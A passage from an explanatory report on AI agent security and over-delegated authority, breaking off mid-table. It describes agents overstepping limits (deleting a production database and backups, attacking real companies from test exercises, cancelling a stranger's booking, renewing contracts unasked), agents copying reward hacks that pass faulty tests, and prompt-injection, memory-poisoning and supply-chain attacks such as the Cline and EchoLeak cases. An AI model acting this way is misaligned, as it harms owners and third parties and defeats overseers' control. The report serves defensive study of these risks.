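The brokers' terms make customers responsible for what their agents do. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that following its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. It is still unclear who would be legally liable if an agent caused losses. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC chairman for the agency's view. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concerns about market integrity and "the accountability of AI developers."

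The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has so far mostly applied its existing rules. In December 2025, it reminded brokers that their obligations still apply when they use generative AI, and it discussed agents for the first time, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) by the law firm Debevoise. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), concluded that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or quality testing, and noted FINRA's view that agents may raise new questions about supervision.

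A year later, a quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of the previous year, and FINRA's advice had become more specific. Almazora reports that FINRA now suggests firms give agents narrow access, keep them out of systems for trading, payments or account changes, keep detailed logs, and maintain clear authority to shut them down. This advice concerns agents that firms use in their own work, whereas a customer's trading agent is designed to have the access that FINRA suggests withholding.

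In September 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, said it planned no extra rules for AI because its existing framework already covered many of the risks. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been more concerned about markets as a whole, and warned in April 2025 that firms relying on the same few models could misjudge risks in the same way. It also warned that trading models might learn to profit from instability and help cause it, without anyone intending this. Sarah Breeden's later remark that existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents suggests a similar concern.

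There is a good case for relying on existing rules when a firm runs the agent. The firm must supervise its trading whether the decisions come from a person, a coded rule or a learned model, and regulators can hold it responsible for failures. Laws against market manipulation also cover a person who posts false news to move a price. These laws are less useful for preventing the damage, because the poster may be anonymous or abroad, and the agents that trade on the false news place genuine orders that aren't meant to mislead anyone.

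The same argument is weaker for retail agents. A customer can limit the money in an account, but cannot practically test the agent against fabricated news or find out how many other accounts use the same model and feed. Brokers can see some of this information for their own customers, and a regulator could collect it from all brokers.

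## Credentials, tools and other agents as routes of attack

When a trading agent buys shares because of a fabricated report, the broker receives a valid order from an authorized account. The person who wrote the report has no access to the account but has still influenced how the agent uses it. Security specialists call a program a *confused deputy* when someone without its permissions gets it to use those permissions on their behalf.

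### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can execute. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who knew the name of the billing file entered that name as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

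The code that wrote the notes had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Forbidding that one file name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and forbidding the whole directory would have stopped customers who had a right to write there. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler needing two sources of authority, the customer's for the notes and Tymshare's for the statistics, with no way to tell the operating system which one applied to a request. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

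Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the notes file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

Like the compiler, an agent has authority from several sources. The compiler treated the file name only as a file name, but an agent receives requests and data as one stream of text, so a stranger's email can affect which action it takes as well as the target. Capabilities would limit what the agent can reach, but they would not stop the email from causing it to misuse a file it needs for its work.

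### A valid credential and an unauthorized act

A credential is a password, key or token that identifies its user to a system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, illustrates the limits of credentials with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The payment system may allow the purchase because the vendor is on the approved list and the price is within the agent's spending limit. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

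The agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and go ahead. An employee would recognize the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional payment software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals.

An attacker could exploit the same gap as in OpenAI's example, though the example itself doesn't involve one. Someone who had broken into an approved vendor's email account could warn the agent that an expensive service will stop at midnight unless the company renews. A spending limit would cap the loss, but it wouldn't block unwanted payments below the limit.

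If a company tells its agent never to enter into contracts, that rule is only text for the model to read unless other software enforces it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of the rule files that agents load before they start work. Between 84 and 96 percent of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the surrounding software.

An agent can also lose its instructions during a long task. When the text becomes too long for the model, the software replaces older parts with a summary. In one set of tests, these summaries kept on average only 17 percent of the user's constraints. Large documents trigger this step sooner, so an attacker might weaken an agent's restrictions by giving it a lot to read.

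### Permissions that strangers can borrow

The largest confirmed case of 2026 in which outsiders exploited a deployed AI tool appears to be the one at Instagram. Its owner, Meta, ran an AI-assisted support tool that emailed password-reset links on request to users who had lost access to their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore have a link for someone else's account sent to themselves, then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

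The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that 20,225 people were affected. That total is an upper bound because it may include owners who reset their own passwords. Meta discovered the breach on 31 May, more than six weeks after it began on 17 April. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* lists the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora among the accounts taken, and says that hackers reportedly sold many high-profile accounts. The intruders could see private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta does not know what they looked at. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the breach, canceled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove their identity again.

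Accounts of the cause differ. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers say the chatbot changed the email address on an account when they asked it to. Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) calls the case a confused deputy. On this reading, the system lacked a safeguard that support workers used to provide, since they would have refused to let a stranger redirect a celebrity's recovery email.

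Meta's explanation suggests that a check in the code would be more dependable than human review. A support worker might have noticed a suspicious request about the White House account, but would have had less to go on with requests about thousands of ordinary accounts. A check in the code would have stopped all of them, regardless of the chatbot's output. It is also doubtful that this was prompt injection, since the attackers made an ordinary request through the channel meant for it.

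Giving an agent permission to read data can be dangerous even if the agent cannot change anything. In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Hidden instructions in material that Copilot processed could make it send company data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. Hive Security reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and describes EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" prompt injection demonstrated in a production AI system. No theft using the flaw is known, and Microsoft has since fixed it.

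Requiring approval before an assistant sends an email would not fully prevent such a leak. As OpenAI's guide points out, the data may leave by another permitted path, and a company cannot always undo a disclosure.

### Tools and extensions

Tenet Security's fake error reports reached coding assistants through Sentry, a legitimate service that was working normally. An attacker can also offer a malicious tool. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate guidance that CISA and its partner agencies released in May 2026, describes "squatting," in which someone publishes a harmful tool or agent under the name of a legitimate one or a similar name. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and tend to favor tools that are described persuasively.

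In February 2026 an attacker altered a coding agent called Cline before it reached its users. The weakness was in another agent, which Cline's developers had installed on 21 December 2025 to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could file a report, and that the sorting agent could run commands. A report with instructions in its title could therefore make the agent run a stranger's code.

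The sorting agent could read the project's code on GitHub but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the program that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. The release program would load the altered files the next time it ran, giving the attacker access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline.

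Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the report on 9 February, and then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. While replacing the keys, its staff deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the key that was still valid to publish an unauthorized version, which also installed a separate agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The unauthorized version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

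The harm was small only because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Cline found no malicious code in the release. The attacker could have used the same key to install password-stealing software on the same machines. Cline's developers concluded that they had in effect given every GitHub user access to a command line.

Such an attack has a much larger reach when the assistant is popular. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's commentary, says that a 2025 attack compromised Amazon's coding assistant Q, which had more than 950,000 installations. That number does not measure how many users were harmed.

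A service provider may also try to influence the agents that connect to its service. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts to obtain their operating instructions and data from the user's computer. The company used the prompts to combat abuse, and said in December 2026 that it would stop. A customer who checks only that a tool comes from a well-known company would not have caught this.

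### Stored memory

Many agents save notes, such as a customer's preferences or the solution to an earlier problem, for use in later tasks. An attacker who gets a sentence into those notes through a web page or email can influence unrelated tasks. In one experiment cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the attacker had no direct access to a web agent's memory, but the agent read a single manipulated product page and saved the page's instructions there. It later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks.

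Attacks on real products have followed the same pattern. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example of poisoning that changed behavior long after the original interaction. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. Researchers carried out these attacks, and no confirmed crime committed through an agent's memory seems to be on record. However, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for a related method, planting instructions in material that agents read.

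An agent's memory can make a statement look more trustworthy than its source. If an email tells the invoice agent that a supplier has a new bank account, the agent might first save "an unverified email gives a new account for this supplier." When the software later merges the agent's notes to save space, the entry could become "the supplier's account is" followed by the attacker's number. The next invoice agent would find what looks like an established fact.

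*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the term *authority collapse* for cases where a merged note keeps a claim but loses the limits its source placed on using it. This occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. The resulting unauthorized actions were eliminated when each note was stored with a separate label stating how far the agent could rely on it. But a model has to assign that label when it writes the note, and an attacker might be able to mislead it then.

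Deleting the attacker's page or email does not remove a note the agent saved from it. Removing text from the current conversation may not be enough either, because the server that runs the model can keep the results of processing that text. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these stored results changed a protected decision even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. Rebuilding the stored results fixed the problem every time.

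### Messages from other agents

Agents increasingly divide work among themselves, and each may trust what the others send. In one scenario from the six agencies' guidance, an agent has broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

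The keys that identify agents are an obvious target. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys by leaving a database open, according to Curity. Anyone who copied an agent's key could have posted under its name, and other agents reading the network would have had no way to notice. The number of keys misused cannot be inferred from the exposure.

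An agent can influence others without impersonating anyone or giving orders. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass it. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

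| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from separate experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first round of teamwork, 33 percent of agents cheated, although the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and many gave it as their reason for copying. They also learned a working method from the cheat, which may explain why rejecting it did not stop the copying.

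The effect lasted within a conversation but mostly disappeared when a new agent took over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. On another, none of 3,055 submissions contained a cheat.

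These results matter for deliberate attacks because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, as an attacker who controlled one agent could. A message from the cheater recommending the method did not increase cheating, since 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 without it. Working code in the shared record was enough to spread the cheat, and a filter that looks for planted instructions would have found none.

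But the cheat helped the other agents pass their own tests. Leaking customer data or paying a stranger would not help them in the same way, and Vaid did not test whether such harmful actions spread. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and nobody was trying to get past a company's defenses. The results therefore show that a bad example can spread through a group of agents, but not that an attacker can use one compromised agent to take over the rest.

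About 80 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That ranking may not hold elsewhere. In experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. With one unmarked cheat in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. An attacker who can forge that mark would therefore have more influence than one who can only post messages.

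### Two ways of dividing the risks

Two widely used documents classify these dangers differently. OWASP, known for its lists of common software flaws, published ten categories for agents on 9 December 2025. Most describe an attack or a failure, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a real incident for most of the ten. The six agencies' guidance has five categories, which mostly describe where in a system or an organization the weakness lies.

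Neither document sorts the Meta or Cline incidents, but their definitions suggest the following placements.

| Problem | OWASP category | Agencies' category |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's tool sends a stranger a reset link | Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege |
| A report's title makes Cline's sorting agent run commands | Agent goal hijack; unexpected code execution | Behavior |
| That agent shares a cache with the release program | No separate category | Design and configuration |
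| A malicious tool imitates a legitimate one | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Structural |
| A web page plants a note in an agent's memory | Memory and context poisoning | No separate category |
| A forged message misleads other agents | Insecure inter-agent communication | Structural |
| One agent's error spreads through the others | Cascading failures | Structural |
| An agent conceals what it is doing, with no attacker involved | Rogue agents | Behavior |
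| Nobody can establish which agent caused an error | No separate category | Accountability |

OWASP's two remaining categories are tool misuse and human-agent trust exploitation, in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action. The false repairs that Pasquini and colleagues got agents to recommend could lead to this kind of exploitation. The categories overlap, since TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives excessive privilege as one cause of tool misuse, although privilege abuse has its own entry.

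OWASP's list is more useful for planning a security test, because most entries suggest something to try. A tester who used only the agencies' categories could easily overlook memory, which the guidance mentions as part of the attack surface but doesn't list as a separate risk. The agencies' list is better for deciding who must fix a problem. Fixing the problems behind Cline's incident required changes to the agent's permissions, the shared cache and the way staff replaced keys, and a report that recorded the incident only as "goal hijack" would have covered none of these.

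The accountability category matters most after an attack. When several agents share the work of planning, retrieving information and making a payment, each may keep only a partial log, and investigators may not be able to find the decision that caused the error. Under OpenAI's guide, companies should keep records that link each action to the person who requested it, the agent that performed it and the task it belonged to. For the subscription renewal, such a record would show a valid credential and an approved vendor, but no request from anyone to sign a contract.

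## When authority is over-delegated

The invoice agent in OpenAI's guide could try to renew a subscription because its credentials covered purchases that had nothing to do with processing invoices. Its owner had *over-delegated*, which means granting a system more authority than one of these tests allows:

- The task: does the job require this authority?
- The evidence: has anyone shown that the system uses such authority well, in conditions like those in which it will work?
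- Supervision: can the people responsible notice a wrong action and undo it before it does serious harm?

Over-delegation is a fault in what a system is permitted to do, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Errors can happen under sensible permissions too. Suppose the login model locks out an employee logging in from a hotel. If the company has measured how often this happens and can unlock the account in minutes, it has not over-delegated. If the model is also allowed to delete accounts permanently, the company has over-delegated, even if the model never deletes one.

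### Applying the three tests

Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the term *least privilege* for limiting permissions to the minimum a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to apply this principle to each agent and to adjust the limit as the agent's task changes. A list of an agent's own permissions can understate what it can do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, and may also be able to do more through other agents it can influence.

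Evidence about an agent can go out of date. A company may test an agent thoroughly in March, then replace its model in June and connect it to a new payment system in September. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind the evidence, so that the agent's authority changes when one of them no longer holds.

To supervise a system that acts on its own, people must be able to notice its mistakes and undo them. A bank can reverse a wrong fee, but only if somebody sees it. A deleted database is easy to notice but hard to recover without a backup.

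A system's authority can suit its task even when the system isn't accurate enough to justify that authority. In 2021 the US property company Zillow was buying houses to resell, relying on its own price forecasts. A business that buys houses has to make offers, so the authority to make them suited the task, but the forecasts weren't accurate enough. Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million for the fourth (Zillow Group, 2021). The chief executive, Rich Barton, closed the house-buying business and told investors that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had assumed (Fortune, 2021). People ran the business and could have stopped buying sooner, so this is a case of relying too much on a model rather than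 of a machine acting alone.

Conversely, a reliable agent may have permissions it does not need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access key gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. The quality of its summaries does not justify that access. Researchers have shown that instructions planted in a public project could make such an assistant publish its user's private code.

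### Accidents without an attacker

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, had a 30-hour outage after a coding agent that was trying to fix something else deleted its main database and the backups with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. According to Crane, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a mismatch, searched the code for credentials and found a key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it also allowed any other operation at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

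*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side of the story. Railway offered narrower keys, but its design made it easy to create one with "more access than the work required." Its website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered all the data and says the backups had only seemed to be gone. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. PocketOS had thus failed the task test, and Railway's interface made supervision useless because nobody can step in within nine seconds.

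In August 2026 a smaller accident prompted an official warning. An Australian named Andrew used an agent to book his gym classes. When he was fourth on a waiting list, the agent removed the person at the top. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked a user's identity for bookings and for joining a waiting list, but not for cancellations. Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not, because adding someone else to the list required that person's authorization. Reports differ on whether the agent acted before or after Andrew asked about moving up, and some commentators blame his question. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as specification gaming and advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions.

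Andrew's agent could cancel other people's places because a stranger's software was faulty, although nobody had authorized it to do so. A review of the permissions Andrew had given it would probably have found nothing unusual, so an agent with open internet access has to be treated as having more authority than its owner meant to give it.

Accounts of a third case, a disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, differ mainly over how serious it was and whether an AI agent's choice deserves any of the blame. The Standard, relaying a Financial Times report, says that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment," and that a system customers used was down for 13 hours. Amazon calls this inaccurate. It says the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the cause was a misconfigured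 role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected." Amazon offers this as proof that AI was not to blame, but the excess permissions are also an example of over-delegation.

No one knows how common such accidents are. The security company Cyera, which sells protection against this kind of damage, advertises a collection of 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Without the number of agents in use, a count of failures doesn't give an accident rate. The collection is best used as a list of cases to check.

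### Test agents that reached real systems

The most detailed account of agents exceeding their limits without an attacker comes from Anthropic. Before releasing a model, the company tests its hacking skills in exercises where the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. An outside partner built several of these exercises, whose instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first cases on 30 July, and a longer assessment followed in September.

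In the September account, Anthropic describes four incidents in seven test runs, each of which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
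- An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic now attributes the models' behavior in these cases to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, and says it found no attempt to hide anything. It first called the cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but has since withdrawn that reading. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the run and made it clearer that the target was real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

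All three tests apply. The exercises did not need the internet. The evidence was missing because Anthropic had never tested its models in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. Supervision failed for months in the Opus 4.6 case, which dates from January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff found it in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator investigating the incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

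Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably detected the behavior. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion as the model, that nothing was real.

Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in a simulated repeat of its exercise, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, so training can reduce the problem. But Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents, with any of the models, including Mythos 5, would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026)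 lists models from OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot that also got out of their test environments that summer.

### How much evidence supports the authority

Zhao and colleagues' survey of IT operations grades each system by the strongest evaluation anyone has reported for it, which is one way to apply the evidence test.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal without a test | The design is feasible |
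| E1 | Benchmark cases, including faults that researchers introduced | How accurate the system is on those cases |
| E2 | Real incidents from the past, replayed | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Use inside a company, or a study with users | People use the system, though outcomes may be no better |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in a live service | Whether the service recovers better, and with what side effects |

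Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, fourteen only give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, make changes on their own within set limits. None prepares an action and then waits for a person to approve it. Twelve have evidence at grade E3, and none has reached E4. Most of the E3 evidence concerns advice or investigation.

There is little evidence for the two systems that can make changes, Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist follows written troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. The evidence for it is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which did not analyze how to reverse a bad repair. STRATUS can undo its own changes and comes with a proof that it will not leave a service worse off. The proof assumes that nothing else is changing the service at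 the same time and that every undo works perfectly. Its developers tested STRATUS only on benchmarks (grade E1).

Evidence is scarcer for systems with more authority because testing real changes exposes a real service to the mistakes the test is meant to count. A company can check a system that only gives advice against thousands of old incidents at no risk, but it cannot learn from old records what would have happened if an agent had restarted a different server. Narya has E4 evidence because its narrow range of actions made a live comparison acceptable.

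A benchmark score can also measure something other than the ability an agent needs to act on its own. On OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 failures, agents named the right service in 76.0 percent of cases, correctly explained how the failure had spread in 61.5 percent, and found the complete set of causes in 20.7 percent. The 76.0 percent score might justify letting an agent choose which engineer to wake up, but it would be a poor reason to let the agent carry out the repair.

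None of the grades requires testing against an attacker, so an agent could earn an E4 and still accept a planted diagnosis like those in Pasquini and colleagues' trials. For a system that reads untrusted input, the evidence test should also include results from testing under attack.

### A rule for deciding whether to automate

A company can put ordinary errors and attacks into one calculation. Suppose it makes *n* decisions a year and saves *D* dollars on each one it automates. A share *e* of the decisions are wrong, and each error costs *L*. The chance of a successful attack within a year is *q*, and the largest loss an attacker could cause through the system is *M*. Automating is worth it when

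*nD* > *neL* + *qM*

Take a company with *n* = 100,000 decisions, *D* = $2, *e* = 0.1 percent, *L* = $500, *q* = 5 percent and *M* = $10 million. These figures are illustrative.

| Version | Savings | Ordinary errors | Attacks | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $200,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | −$350,000 |
| Perfect accuracy | $200,000 | $0 | $500,000 | −$300,000 |
| Largest loss capped at $1 million | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | +$100,000 |

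Even if the system made no ordinary errors, the company would still be $300,000 short. A cap on what the system can do, such as a daily payment limit enforced by other software, makes the same imperfect model worth using.

The company can get *n* and *D* from its accounts and estimate *e* from a sample of past decisions. *L* is harder to estimate, because most errors are cheap and a few are very expensive. The company has little basis for estimating *q*, because few companies have suffered such an attack, some victims may not have noticed, and a new attack method can suddenly raise the chance. In the example, automation pays only if *q* is below 1.5 percent, and nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance. With the cap, the limit rises to 15 percent, so the company can be badly wrong about *q* and still make the right decision. The company also has the most control over *M*,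 which depends largely on the permissions it sets. Lowering *M* may also reduce *q* by making the system a less attractive target.

The term *qM* is crude. It allows for one attack a year and assumes that each successful attack does the greatest possible damage, although many attackers would take less. It also averages a rare disaster over many years. In the original example, the company gains $150,000 in most years and loses almost $10 million in the occasional bad one, which a small company would not survive. Experience would also mislead the company's managers, because the chance of ten years without a successful attack is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. After ten such years, they would have seen $1.5 million in gains and no sign of a problem.

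Ordinary errors can also occur together. If a software update causes all of a year's 100 errors in one afternoon, the average number is unchanged, but staff may be unable to correct them all in time, and each will do more harm. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) presents a more elaborate model that finds the minimum oversight needed for a required level of quality. This model has a related limit because it assumes that the parts of a system fail independently, so its results weaken if the failures share a hidden cause.

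### Why organizations grant too much

Broad permissions save work at the start. Agents are useful because they can handle tasks nobody planned for, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says this "tempts developers to expose broad tool inventories and credentials at initialization." Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies says that organizations often grant too much access during design, and gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the requester's. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the company grants broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once, at the start.

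Over-delegation is older than AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report which found that people and programs with access to cloud systems used only 1 percent of their permissions, and a 2022 study which found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more authority than they needed. The GitHub figure is so high that it probably reflects default settings more than individual decisions. Excess permissions persist because most of their holders never use them, so they seem harmless.

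Agents sometimes use powerful tools when narrower ones would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any one of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30 percent of the tasks. Qwen3-8B did so most often, in 64.9 percent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

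The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Many engineers would do the same after two failures, so the study's definition is strict. Still, the PocketOS accident began this way, when an agent met an obstacle and looked for a credential with more access. Companies can't count on an agent to ignore such credentials if it can reach them.

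Narrow permissions also have a drawback, because the agent must keep asking for more. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93 percent of its requests, and many eventually stop reading them. Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by the time they have used it 750 times. Anthropic describes this as a gradual accumulation of trust. Like the trial periods for repair and trading agents, those sessions probably involved no attacker.

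### The cost of delegating too little

The decision rule as stated is biased against automation because it assumes that staff never err and cannot be deceived. Zhao and colleagues note that classic studies of outages found that operators' own actions were a prominent cause. A company should instead count only the errors and attacks that automation adds beyond those of its staff. Suppose the staff in the example get 0.2 percent of decisions wrong, twice the system's rate, and an attacker has a 3 percent chance each year of tricking them into the same $10 million loss. Automation then prevents $50,000 of errors and adds $200,000 of expected attack losses. Including the $200,000 that automation saves, the company gains $50,000, even without a cap.

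These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but the objection is sound. Delay itself can also do harm, as it does in security operations. A company that requires approval for everything may end up with less supervision than one that requires it rarely, because its staff will approve the dangerous request along with the trivial ones.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest stretches for which Anthropic's coding agent worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than people give them. However, Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people use it more. Its finding also concerns only what the models can do, which is one part of the evidence test, and doesn't address whether anyone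 could undo their mistakes.

The sensible amount of authority to delegate therefore depends on the action, even for the same agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk in fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with little authority and borrow more for a limited time, at a price that rises with the power it requests. They have not yet tested whether agents would borrow sparingly. The invoice agent could have permanent permission to match invoices with orders, since anyone can redo the matching, but have to ask each time before committing the company to a new contract.

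## Energy, industry, transport and defense: wrong decisions with physical effects

The rule for deciding whether to automate converts every error and attack into dollars, which works for refunds and locked accounts but less well when software moves valves, aircraft or missiles. People may have a chance to stop one error but not another with the same dollar cost, and a death has no agreed dollar value.

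### Five measures of severity

| Question | Milder case | More severe case |
|---|---|---|
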